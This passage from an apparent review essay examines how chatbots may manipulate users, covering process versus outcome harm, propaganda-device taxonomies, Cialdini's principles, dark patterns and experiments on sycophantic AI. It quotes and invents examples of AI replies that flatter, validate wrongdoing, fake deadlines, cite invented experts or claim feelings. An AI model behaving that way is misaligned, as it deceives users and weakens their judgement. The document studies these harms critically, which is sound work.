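The "no" in the table also has a problem, because an argument can be true, relevant and sound while leaving out what the listener most wanted to know. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) describes a discussion about abortion between Anna and Bob. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her pro-choice position, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion from them. Everything she does say is accurate, and she sincerely believes her conclusion.

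Breakey calls this "rational manipulation". It requires that the persuader deliberately withhold true evidence for fear that it will mislead the listener, and that the listener have no compelling reason to expect this. He thinks it is usually wrong because Bob hasn't agreed to it, Anna substitutes her judgement for his, and Bob then acts on a belief that isn't fully his own. It may also cause more ordinary harm. Bob can't defend his new belief when he hears the missing facts, and if he finds out what Anna did, he may stop trusting her even when she is right.

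Breakey allows one-sided argument in many cases. People expect a barrister or a salesman to argue for one side. Someone short of time may stick to her best points, and someone writing for a large audience can't address every reader's concerns. The last two reasons usually don't apply to a chatbot, because it has room for another paragraph and is talking to one person, who may have told it what worries her. Whether the first applies depends on what users expect. Someone who opens a shop's sales chatbot should expect a sales pitch, but someone who asks a general assistant for help probably expects a fair summary.

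El-Sayed and colleagues could answer that Anna's argument isn't rational persuasion. Their list of model features includes cherry-picking, and they already excluded arguments in jargon the listener can't understand. Both classifications are reasonable, but if they reclassify every troubling case of rational persuasion as manipulation, the "no" becomes true by definition.

Reclassification is less plausible when the persuader gives complete and honest reasons. George Tsai argues that even this can be insulting and intrusive, and can be paternalistic if it comes from distrust in the other person's ability to weigh the evidence about her own good. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees that rational persuasion can be objectionable, but because it goes against the person's will. Bondy (2024) replies to Tsai that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is so because it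 interferes with someone's inquiry to improve her beliefs. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, starts from the more favourable premise that offering people reasons on moral matters is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents.

The explanation based on the person's will is the easiest to apply to software, since a chatbot may not distrust anybody. Suppose a woman asks an assistant for recipes, and each time it adds an accurate paragraph about the risks of her weight, even after she asks it to stop. This isn't manipulation under any of the usual definitions, but her complaint is about how the assistant treats her, so it would still be valid if she lost weight.

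Scale adds a difficulty that would not be visible in any single conversation. Thomas Mitchell argues that mass communication can mislead people even when it consists only of rational persuasion, because the communicator can choose who sees which arguments. For example, when a town is voting on a new bypass, an assistant could truthfully tell commuters that it will shorten their journeys and high street residents that it will reduce the noise outside their windows. If the assistant never mentions the cost to either group, each may think it has heard the main argument. Mitchell et al. (2024) argue more generally that online settings are especially conducive to wrongful rational persuasion.

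Critics never see these arguments, so they can't answer them as they would a one-sided newspaper column. If most of the town uses the same assistant, residents may not hear the missing points from each other either. A rater who checked these replies one at a time would probably find nothing wrong. She would need to compare the replies different groups received, or look at the state of the town's debate, which is an outcome.

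### Five reasons for putting the process first

El-Sayed and colleagues want to address process harm as well as outcome harm. They think existing policies, such as bans on content that encourages self-harm, work well in clear-cut cases, and they present their approach as an addition to them. They give five reasons for concentrating on process: the nature of the interaction, consensus, tractability, neglectedness and "double impact".

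Long, back-and-forth conversations could also make a good tutor more effective, so they aren't by themselves a reason to prioritize process over outcome. But filters that look for dangerous advice can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. If fifty harmless-looking replies gradually isolate someone from her friends, such a filter may find no single reply to block. A search for manipulative techniques could find the pattern, but only if it covered the whole conversation.

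The appeal to consensus assumes that people agree more about whether manipulation is wrong than about whether some outcomes are harmful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) casts doubt on this because it reports that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. People can condemn a false deadline without sharing a definition of manipulation, but they also agree about the clearest harmful outcomes, such as self-harm. The argument is most useful in politics, where voters disagree about whether a changed vote is a bad result but might agree that nobody should change it by lying.

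A stronger argument for focusing on process harm is that it is more tractable. An eating disorder has many causes, and a developer may never learn that one of its users has developed one, but it can inspect a model's replies before releasing the model. Akbulut and colleagues add that researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment just to measure it. Counting cues doesn't measure damage to autonomy, just as recording a change of mind doesn't measure damage to someone's life, and Akbulut and colleagues call both measures proxies. But a developer can change what its model writes, whereas it has little control over what happens to users afterwards.

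The argument from neglect is weaker than it was in 2024, when El-Sayed and colleagues wrote that technology companies mainly governed outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues report that by 2026 several developers had begun to mention manipulation or related concepts in the documents they publish about their models. Some neglect remains in law, since the European Union bans manipulative AI practices only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Neglect is a reason to work on a problem only if the problem matters, so this argument depends on the others.

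### Double impact as a prediction

Double impact is the only one of the five arguments that should persuade someone who cares only about outcomes. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that manipulation makes people less able to make informed choices, so they more often choose something that isn't best for them. This causal claim could be false, but if it is true, reducing manipulation should prevent many bad outcomes.

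Giving people good reasons can cause less harm than using guilt, because good reasons are more likely to persuade the people who would benefit. Suppose 100 people ask about calorie tracking, which would help 80 of them and harm the 20 who are underweight. One assistant explains the benefits and warns that underweight people shouldn't do it. It persuades 40 of the 80 and 2 of the 20, so about 5% of the people it persuades come to harm. A second assistant uses guilt, which persuades half of each group, or 40 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, so 20% of the people it persuades come to harm.

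These numbers are invented, and small changes to the example would remove or reverse the difference. If the first assistant left out the warning, its accurate facts might also persuade half of each group, just as guilt did. If the second assistant used guilt only on people who would benefit, it would do better than the first. The prediction is therefore most plausible when the reasons cover whatever matters to this particular user and the manipulator doesn't know or care what is good for her.

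Transcripts from real users couldn't show on their own whether manipulative methods cause worse outcomes. Systems that manipulate people may more often have bad goals, such as selling an overpriced product, and a bad goal would produce bad outcomes even with honest methods. To isolate the effect of the methods, researchers would have to give an honest assistant and a manipulative one the same goals and assign people to them at random.

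Akbulut and colleagues suggest that process harms may predict harmful outcomes, but they found that how often a model used cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. This finding counts against a simple version of double impact, in which more cues always mean more harm. It doesn't test whether process harms predict harmful outcomes, because a change of mind isn't necessarily bad for the person.

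A better test would use choices with a known right answer for each participant, such as two insurance plans that provide the same cover at different prices. Each assistant would recommend the more expensive plan to half of its participants and the cheaper plan to the other half. Double impact predicts that the manipulative assistant's participants would choose the more expensive plan more often than the other assistant's participants. If both groups chose equally well, the assistant's goal would matter more than its method, at least for choices like this one. Researchers could also ask participants a month later whether they would choose the same plan again, although someone who never noticed the manipulation might be happy with the wrong plan.

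## Older lists of propaganda techniques and influence principles

Researchers need a list of manipulative methods before they can count them or test whether they lead to worse choices. Many entries on current AI lists come from, or closely resemble, older work on propaganda, compliance, errors of judgement and website design.

### Seven devices and their successors

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1937), in *How to Detect Propaganda*, described seven devices for American newspaper readers to watch for:

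- Name calling: giving a person or idea a bad name, such as "heretic" or "red"
- Glittering generalities: attaching words like "freedom" and "progress" to a programme
- Transfer: borrowing the prestige of something people revere, such as a church or the flag
- Testimonial: having somebody endorse a cigarette or a policy
- Plain folks: appearing to be just like the audience
- Card stacking: distorting the facts or leaving some out
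- Band wagon: claiming that everybody is doing it

The article was unsigned, but *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* (Sproule, 2001) attributes it to Clyde Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College. The department-store owner Edward Filene funded the Institute because he worried that the public was vulnerable to extremist propagandists. Within a few years, about a million schoolchildren were using the Institute's approach.

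Miller objected partly to the process, arguing that an intelligent citizen wouldn't want propagandists to use his emotions without his knowledge, even for good ends. He was describing something close to what El-Sayed and colleagues now call process harm. But finding a device in a speech didn't show whether the speech was harmful. The Institute's 1939 book, excerpted in *The Iconography of Propaganda Analysis*, describes devices that "good and bad" propagandists use, and the Institute told readers to judge the propaganda's purpose separately.

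Critics thought this wasn't enough. During the war of words between Britain and Nazi Germany, the columnist Max Lerner complained that the Institute was producing "amateur detectives" who looked for propaganda in every warning about the Nazis. Sproule also describes social scientists' complaints that the categories overlapped too much for counting and that, in experiments, teaching people the devices did not reliably stop propaganda from changing their attitudes.

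Computer scientists later used such lists to develop software that finds propaganda. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) took 18 techniques from earlier lists and had six professionals mark the passages that used them in 451 articles. They chose professionals because ordinary readers seldom recognised propaganda they agreed with. They included only techniques that journalists use and that a reader can recognise from the article alone. They left out card stacking, which Miller had called the hardest device to detect, because an annotator would need other sources to know what the writer had omitted.

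The annotators found 7,485 instances. Emotionally loaded language and name calling made up half of them, but straw men (distorted versions of an opponent's position) appeared only 15 times. In *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) then cut the list to 14 techniques so that each would have enough examples. They combined straw men with red herrings and whataboutism (answering a criticism with a charge of hypocrisy) and dropped deliberate vagueness. The shorter list was for a competition in which research teams developed software on the 2019 articles and tested it on 90 new ones from the same sources.

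The number rose again when researchers moved to other material. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021) defines 22 techniques for memes, and *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 for parliamentary debates and social media posts. These totals depend on what the researchers studied and how much material they had, so they aren't estimates of how many ways there are to persuade people.

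The 2019 list includes scapegoating only as part of causal oversimplification, which means assuming one cause where there are several. An annotator would give the same label to a passage blaming refugees for a recession and to the claim that World War II would never have happened if France hadn't declared war on Germany. El-Sayed and colleagues list scapegoating separately, as a manipulative strategy. They cite psychological research on it rather than the propaganda corpora, so the resemblance doesn't prove that they took the entry from the earlier list. Their entry also describes what a model might do to a particular user, such as blaming a group in a way that strengthens a prejudice the user already has, whereas a newspaper can only guess at the prejudices of its readers as a whole.

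### How well annotators agreed

Even the professionals often marked different passages. In the 2019 project, two annotators read each article independently, then settled the final labels with a third person. Da San Martino and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called gamma, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Before any discussion, the two pairs of annotators scored 0.30 and 0.34 on which passages to mark, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique also had to match.

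The gap between those two sets of figures is small, which suggests that annotators rarely labeled the same passage differently. More often, one marked a passage that the other had not. Only one annotator had spotted 11,122 of the instances, and 5,921 of these remained after the discussion. Taken at face value, that is almost four-fifths of the finished corpus. Either annotator working alone would have missed many instances and marked many others that the group later rejected.

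Some published agreement figures look better because they compare each annotator with the final labels, which the annotators had helped decide in the 2019 project. Da San Martino and colleagues calculated their average of 0.6 for the 2020 competition this way, and *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021) uses the same method. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) instead compares annotators with one another, on 20 Indian news articles that deliberately included ambiguous cases.

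| Texts | Comparison | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 2019 | Two annotators before discussion | Gamma, passage and technique | 0.24 and 0.28 |
| News articles, 2019 | Each annotator with the final labels | Gamma, passage and technique | 0.39 to 0.74 |
| Memes, 2021 | Each annotator with the final labels | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.56 to 0.91 |
| Indian news articles, 2026 | Pairs of annotators | F1 (overlap between marked passages) | 0.63 |

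These measures work differently, so the table can't show which team of annotators was best. People may find it easier to judge a whole article than to pick out the passages that make it propaganda. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) applies detectors trained on the 2019 corpus to text written by language models. Its annotators agreed closely on whether each of 200 articles was propaganda, scoring 0.81 and 0.85 on kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. But the researchers dropped doubt, one of their six techniques, because agreement on it was low.

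### Influence principles and biases

The social psychologist Robert Cialdini studied how salespeople, fundraisers and advertisers get people to say yes. *Influence* (1984) attributes their success to six principles: reciprocity (people return favours), commitment and consistency, social proof (people do what others do), liking, authority and scarcity. He later added unity, or shared identity. Cialdini wanted to help readers recognise and resist these pressures, but marketers have also found the book useful.

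The AI lists split liking into several parts. El-Sayed and colleagues cite Cialdini's observation that people agree more readily to requests from someone they like, and their section on trust and rapport includes politeness, flattery and shared interests. They also cite him on how similarity builds trust between people. They hypothesise from this that a model could build rapport faster by pretending to share a user's interests, but they leave open how far people would see an AI system as sharing them.

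Miller had described much the same appeal as "plain folks", giving the example of candidates who pitch hay and eat apple pie in front of reporters. A politician who claims such tastes may be sincere, but a chatbot that says it loves hiking is making a false claim, because it has never been on a hike.

Research on biases began with a different purpose, which was to explain how people judge probabilities and quantities. In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used predictable errors as evidence of the shortcuts people take. In their best-known demonstration of anchoring, they spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

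In El-Sayed and colleagues' list, anchoring means that a model's initial values or suggestions can guide the user's decision. Their example is the set of topics a model raises when someone asks for the "most important" political questions. Unlike the number from the wheel of fortune, which obviously had nothing to do with Africa, a chatbot's first answer usually bears on the question. If someone asks what her old car is worth and the assistant says $8,000, she *should* move her estimate towards that figure, provided the assistant has reasonable grounds for it. To show that the figure biased her, a researcher would have to show that she gave it more weight than it deserved.

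### Dark patterns

Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks that lead people to buy or sign up for things they didn't mean to. According to *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), he collected examples from shopping and travel websites to make users aware of them. One was "confirmshaming", in which a site tries to shame people out of declining an offer.

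Mathur and colleagues used a program to search about 53,000 product pages on 11,000 shopping websites, and found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of the sites. This is a minimum, because the program read only text and visited only some of each site's pages. They also linked the patterns to biases, including anchoring, framing and scarcity bias (valuing something more because it is scarce), so researchers were already using bias research to describe dark patterns before anyone drew up a list for AI.

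A notice that only two coats are left may be true, and a shopper would want to know it. Mathur and colleagues therefore assess separately whether a design creates a false belief. Their example is a discount that appears to be for a limited time but comes back whenever the user reloads the page. They found deceptive behaviour in 234 of the 1,818 cases.

The closest match for false scarcity on the AI lists is the false urgency that Akbulut and colleagues count, such as a chatbot's claim that a fund closes at midnight. This claim is harder to expose than a fake discount on a website, where an investigator can reload the page and see whether the offer returns. If she asks the chatbot the same question again, it may not mention a deadline, and she still won't know whether the fund closes at midnight.

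### When a principle becomes manipulation

According to Cialdini's principle of authority, people tend to go along with someone who appears to be an expert. This is often reasonable, as when a patient who can't read a scan trusts a radiologist. But people may go along whether the expert is real or invented, so the principle can't be used to distinguish an honest appeal to expertise from a fraudulent one.

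The 2024 definition of manipulation adds the missing condition. The output must exploit a bias or misrepresent information, and it must do so in a way likely to make the person decide worse. Suppose the assistant in the investment conversation had appealed to authority in one of these ways:

- It tells the woman, correctly, that the financial regulator warns people against investments they have to make the same day.
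- It invents a finance professor who recommends the technology fund.
- It quotes a real Nobel laureate in chemistry who likes the fund.
- It quotes a real analyst who recommends the fund, and leaves out that nine others advise against it.

Only the regulator's warning is likely to help her decide well. The invented professor is a misrepresentation. The chemist is real, but the assistant relies on her respect for a prize that has nothing to do with choosing funds. The lone analyst is an expert on the right subject, but the omission misleads her.

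The 2019 propaganda list has one label, appeal to authority, for claims that rest only on somebody's word, whether or not that person is an expert. Its annotators judged each article without consulting other sources, so they couldn't have discovered that a cited professor didn't exist. El-Sayed and colleagues list only *false* authority, which they place under deception. They are mainly concerned with models that act as false experts themselves by confidently stating nonsense.

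Miller's article and Mathur and colleagues both handle the condition by comparing a person's decision with one made in better circumstances. In Miller's article, the seven devices make people do things they wouldn't do if they thought calmly. Mathur and colleagues say dark patterns lead users to choices they might not make if fully informed and able to choose an alternative. They use this idea to exclude most features that encourage impulse buying, such as free returns or several photographs of a product, because these don't subvert the shopper's decision. But "might not" is a weak test, since a fully informed shopper might have declined almost anything.

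### From broadcasts to conversations

Miller's propagandist had to address a crowd. He could appeal to people as Catholics, farmers or housewives, but everyone who bought the same newspaper read the same words, so a teacher could easily find examples for a class. Shopping websites are nearly as easy to inspect, because a program can visit them and add products to the basket as a customer would. Chatbots are harder to inspect because they write each message in response to the user's last one. A program testing a chatbot would have to play many different users, and the chatbot might treat each one differently.

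The older labels also describe single passages or design choices. An older list might have labels for both the compliment and the deadline in the investment conversation, but it would have none for changing tactics because the woman resisted. The closest is "nagging", a dark pattern in which a site repeats the same request, but a chatbot can make a different request each time.

Some techniques are also harder to spot in a long exchange. Piskorski and colleagues report that their annotators had particular trouble with red herrings, whataboutism and straw men, which they could recognise only by remembering what the argument was about. The parliamentary transcripts in that corpus averaged around 1,200 words. A user may talk to a chatbot for months, and a rater who sees only the latest reply can't tell whether it distorts something the user said in the first week.

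## Mechanisms that work through the relationship with the user

The compliment in the investment conversation contained no information about either fund. If it helped to sell the risky one, it did so by making the woman like the assistant, so that she listened more kindly to whatever came next. Three of the six mechanisms in the 2024 scheme depend in this way on how the user sees the system, or on what the system has stored about her. El-Sayed and colleagues list these features under them:

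| Mechanism | Model features | Inherent process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Politeness; shared interests; mirroring; praise and flattery; sycophancy and agreeableness; relational statements | Some |
| Anthropomorphism | First-person words; a name or role; simulated feelings; prosody; human-like appearance, gaze, facial expression, touch and gesture | Some, so far as the user gets the false impression that the system is human |
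| Personalisation | Remembering the user; adapting to her preferences, views, psychological profile or mood; using information that identifies her | Little |

They use these judgements to decide which mechanisms developers should tackle first. They rank trust and anthropomorphism in the middle and personalisation at the bottom, though they admit that the ordering "is not an exact science".

### Trust and rapport

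A chatbot can build rapport by being polite, picking up the user's tone and claiming to share her interests. She enjoys the conversation more, which, according to Cialdini's principle of liking, makes her more willing to agree to its requests. In time she may also come to trust the chatbot, which El-Sayed and colleagues define as being willing to depend on it despite the possible bad consequences. If she depends on its advice, she probably checks less of what it tells her, so she is more likely to believe a false deadline.

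A relationship with the user need not be manipulative. A patient, cheerful language tutor may keep a beginner practising, and people are more receptive to good arguments from someone they trust. The relationship becomes manipulative when the system wins the user's trust through something unrelated to the quality of its advice, then uses that trust to get them to accept a bad recommendation.

El-Sayed and colleagues give two reasons for assigning some process harm to rapport. The first is that manipulators can build on it, which seems a weak reason because honest persuaders build on it too. The second is that AI systems have no feelings and can't form bonds with anyone, so a system that acts like a friend always risks deceiving the user about what she is talking to.

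### Praise, agreement and validation

Flattery and sycophancy are the best-studied features in this family, but the two words cover at least three different behaviours.

*Praise* is a favourable judgement of the user or her work, like the remark about the woman's feel for markets. The 1997 study that El-Sayed and colleagues cite found that praise from a computer improved people's opinion of the interaction under some conditions, and they call for more research on it. Praise is useful if it depends on quality. A student who hears that her second paragraph is her best learns something if the assistant wouldn't have said the same about a bad paragraph. Otherwise, it is flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines users' discussions of ChatGPT. Some users lost motivation and began to doubt their work once they realised that their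 confidence came from flattery, while others valued the chatbot's support as a kind of therapy.

*Agreement with false claims* is easier to identify, because someone can check the claim. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which larger models were more likely to agree with users' wrong answers, even in arithmetic. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Their ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and reliability suggest that they mostly didn't notice the difference. One participant who did poorly with the more sycophantic chatbot blamed their own uninformed questions. Another rated the less sycophantic chatbot low on reliability because it had contradicted a mistaken theory that the participant still believed.

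*Validation* is approval of what the user has done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this "social sycophancy" and note that it can involve contradicting the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts them but still tells them what they hoped to hear. In an example from the study reported by Stanford University (2026), a user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

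A fact-checker would find little to correct in that reply. Validation can also be what someone needs, for example if she blames herself for being burgled. It fits the 2024 definition of manipulation when it exploits a person's wish to be in the right and is likely to make her judge her own conduct less accurately.

One reply can do all three. The Decoder quotes GPT-4o's answer to someone who had hung litter on a tree in a park without bins. The answer called the intention to clean up "commendable", treated hanging up the litter as fine, and accepted the assumption that the park should have provided bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

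An enthusiastic tone is a poor indicator of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) compares ratings of chatbots with high and low sycophancy. Their ratings differed by 2.17 standard deviations on uncritical agreement and 1.85 on obsequiousness, but only 0.46 on excitement. People can evidently recognise sycophancy when asked about it in a questionnaire, even if they often miss it while trying to get something done.

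### Experiments on sycophantic answers

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models available in 2025 approved of users' conduct. (Their version of GPT-4o predates the update that OpenAI withdrew that year for being too sycophantic.) On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. On 6,560 statements about problematic actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved in 47% of the replies that explicitly took a side. The median model took a side on only 1,432 of these statements, so the rate of open approval across all of them was much lower than 47%.

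Three experiments then tested how such approval affects people. The last two columns show how much participants who received sycophantic replies differed from the others, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Participants | What they did | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagined being in a dispute and read one reply, in a warm or a machine-like style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
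| 801 | Did the same, with the reply labelled as coming from a human or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| 800 | Discussed a real conflict from their own past in an eight-turn chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

"Repair" here means apologising, acting to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. After the live chats, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

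The effects were smallest when people talked about their own lives, which is the case that matters most. The experiment also had no neutral comparison group. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because readers often took neutral replies as approval. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the sycophantic chatbot had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore measured the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval, and some of that difference may come from people accepting blame they didn't deserve.

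*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which used a second pass to remove validating language. In one test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants more likely to blame the other person in a conflict or worse at taking that person's perspective. Neither measure shows whether participants felt they were in the right, but the result is some reason to think the earlier experiments would have found smaller effects if they had used a neutral chatbot for comparison.

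The same project included a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with a chatbot about personal matters such as neglecting their sleep or ending a friendship. The group with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the group with a neutral one, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The sycophantic chatbot's users also came 0.37 points closer to preferring its advice to that of friends and family. They reported stronger intentions to follow its advice, but were no more certain of their own views than the neutral group and no less intellectually humble.

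These effects are small, and a three-week study can't show whether they would grow. But they suggest that sycophancy changes whom people rely on, even when it doesn't change their beliefs. In the project's final study, 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

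Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which sycophantic chatbots made people's political opinions more extreme. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) suggests a milder effect, in which sycophancy stops a chatbot from moderating people's views. Conversations with a baseline chatbot moved people on both sides towards the middle compared with a control group, while conversations with a more sycophantic version had no clear effect.

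The process harm in validation may be best described as users believing they have received a second opinion when they have mostly heard their own. People ask for advice partly to learn what they have overlooked, but Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. Participants still described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" and "fair", and those who considered it more objective were influenced more.

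### Anthropomorphism

When a chatbot writes "I think", the phrase implies a thinker. If the chatbot also has a name and a role, such as "tutor", and expresses a few feelings, the user may begin to attribute human traits to it. She may then respond to it as she would to a person, with sympathy or a sense of obligation. But not all emotions help a persuader. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research in which guilt made people more likely to agree, but anger sometimes made them argue back.

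Suppose the assistant had written to the woman, "I've been thinking about you all week, and I'd be so disappointed if you missed this." The word "I" does little harm by itself. The claim about the week is false whether or not machines have minds, because an ordinary chatbot produces nothing until someone writes to it. The disappointment gives her a reason to invest that has nothing to do with the fund. El-Sayed and colleagues put relational statements like these under trust and rapport, along with romantic innuendo and claims of emotional dependence on the user, but such statements work by making the system seem human.

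A human-like system can also persuade people honestly. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an avatar that presents factual arguments for a greener way to travel. Those arguments would be just as good in print. An appeal becomes manipulative when it would lose its force if the user remembered that no person was behind it, as the appeal to the assistant's disappointment presumably would.

There is less evidence that a human-like style changes what people do. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the same replies to sound like a close friend, and the warmer version did not change how right participants felt or how willing they were to apologise. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes similar findings from conversations about giving to charity, where changes to a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect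 on donations. Both results concern brief encounters. They don't rule out a larger effect on someone who has talked to the same companion chatbot for a year, or on people looking for social connection, whom El-Sayed and colleagues describe as especially easy to influence in this way.

Warmth may also matter indirectly. Ibrahim, Hafner and a colleague reported in another 2026 paper that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues changed the tone of a reply while keeping its content fixed, but a developer who trains a model to be friendlier may change both.

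El-Sayed and colleagues identify the process harm as the false impression that the system is human, and recommend that AI systems be as open as possible about what they are. This would solve the problem for a user who thinks she is writing to a human adviser, but it might do less for someone who knows she is talking to software and feels guilty anyway. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but sycophantic replies influenced them just as much. Those replies were written in a machine-like style, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label would weaken the effect of an AI claiming to have feelings.

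### Personalisation

The assistant personalised its message by remarking accurately on the woman's savings, and those remarks were the most honest part of the conversation. People find a message more relevant when it fits their situation, so they pay more attention to it, remember it better and are more likely to act on it. El-Sayed and colleagues take this explanation from research on computer-tailored nutrition advice.

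They think personalisation may be part of a persuader's responsibility. For example, someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for taking a break that apply to people like him.

Personalisation becomes manipulative when the system uses information about the user to find her weak points. It can choose frightening messages for a user it has identified as prone to anxiety. It can also leave information out. El-Sayed and colleagues describe an assistant that detects a user's doubts about human-caused climate change and then shows him less information that contradicts his view. This has much the same effect as sycophancy, but the transcript might not contain any statement of agreement for a rater to mark.

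Researchers disagree about how much personalisation adds to the persuasive power of AI. Three findings seem to conflict:

- Matz and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than AI messages without tailoring.
- Salvi and colleagues (2025) reported a large advantage for a persuader with personal data, which raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. If persuasion were otherwise a coin toss, this would raise the chance from 50% to about 64%.
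- Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found only small effects from personalisation in large experiments, where the amount of factual detail mattered more.

Akbulut and colleagues, who contrast the first and third findings, suggest that the researchers may have meant different things by personalisation. The comparisons differ too. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes the 81.2% as an advantage over a persuader without personal data, and infers that researchers agree on the "decisive role" of personalisation. But *Sensed but Not Told* describes a result in which GPT-4, given demographic information, outperformed *human* debaters. If this is the same result, the figure includes any advantage GPT-4 has over humans even without the data, so it doesn't measure how much the data contributed.

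Psychological profiles also differ from demographic facts. Knowing that someone is easily worried may suggest which argument to use, even if knowing that she is 43 and has a degree does not. In *Successive Training Stages*, the models receive each participant's age, gender, education, ethnicity, employment and political orientation, along with a value the participant described in their own words. An experimenter who found that all this information together increased persuasion would not know which part was responsible.

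Even the unpersonalised version of a chatbot may be personalised to some degree. El-Sayed and colleagues count the ability to take a user's earlier messages into account as personalisation, and any chatbot that can follow a conversation has it. If the woman mentions in her second message that she is worried about losing money, the chatbot can respond to that worry without a profile. A profile might therefore add a lot to a single written message but little to a conversation, in which case Matz and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues could both be right.

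Few experiments directly test the effect of personalisation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalised its messages. A short questionnaire also provides much less information about a user than a system could learn from months of conversations, so small effects in experiments don't rule out larger effects from an assistant with a long memory.

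### Are these manipulations or only amplifiers?

One could object that none of the three families is a kind of manipulation, because anyone who wants to persuade people, honestly or not, benefits from being trusted, seeming human and knowing the audience. On this view, all three are conditions that make other techniques more effective, and manipulation begins only when somebody adds a lie or a threat.

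El-Sayed and colleagues partly accept this objection. They say personalisation does little damage by itself but makes manipulative strategies more effective. They are less consistent about rapport, which they describe as carrying an inherent "risk of process harm" in their main text but inherent "process harm" in their appendix. Akbulut and colleagues' choice of cues also fits the objection. None of their eight cues comes from these families, because the experts they consulted considered other cues more important for tracking threats to people's ability to deliberate.

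The objection seems right about personalisation. In each of the troubling examples, the system did something else wrong, such as frightening the user or hiding evidence from him. If a developer removed the system's memory to prevent this, the system would also be unable to give the person with burnout the same advice.

Anthropomorphism is a mixed case. Using a name or the word "I" is at most a condition, but "I've been thinking about you all week" is a false statement meant to influence the listener. One could classify such statements as deception and leave the rest of anthropomorphism on the list of conditions.

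The objection fails for validation. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic replies changed how participants judged their own behaviour through approval alone, without preparing them for a later trick. Validation can't always be reclassified as deception either, because some validating claims can't be checked, such as the claim that someone's two years of pretending to be unemployed came from a "genuine desire" to understand a relationship. Under Akbulut and colleagues' measure, a chatbot that approved of everything its users did but used none of the eight cues would have a manipulative propensity of 0%.

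## Mechanisms that work through falsehood, pressure and framing

Seven of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues count correspond to entries under a single mechanism, "manipulative strategies", in El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 scheme. These are mostly forms of pressure, such as appeals to guilt and fear. The scheme's two remaining mechanisms are deception and alteration of the choice environment, which is the way a system arranges and describes someone's options.

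A lie gives someone false information to reason from. Pressure makes one option feel worse than it is, or leaves the person too little time or confidence to think. Framing can change a person's decision even when every fact is correct, because it changes what they compare and what they notice first. El-Sayed and colleagues rank deception and manipulative strategies as the riskiest mechanisms. They put framing in the middle, alongside trust and anthropomorphism, because every conversation involves arranging information somehow.

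### Deception

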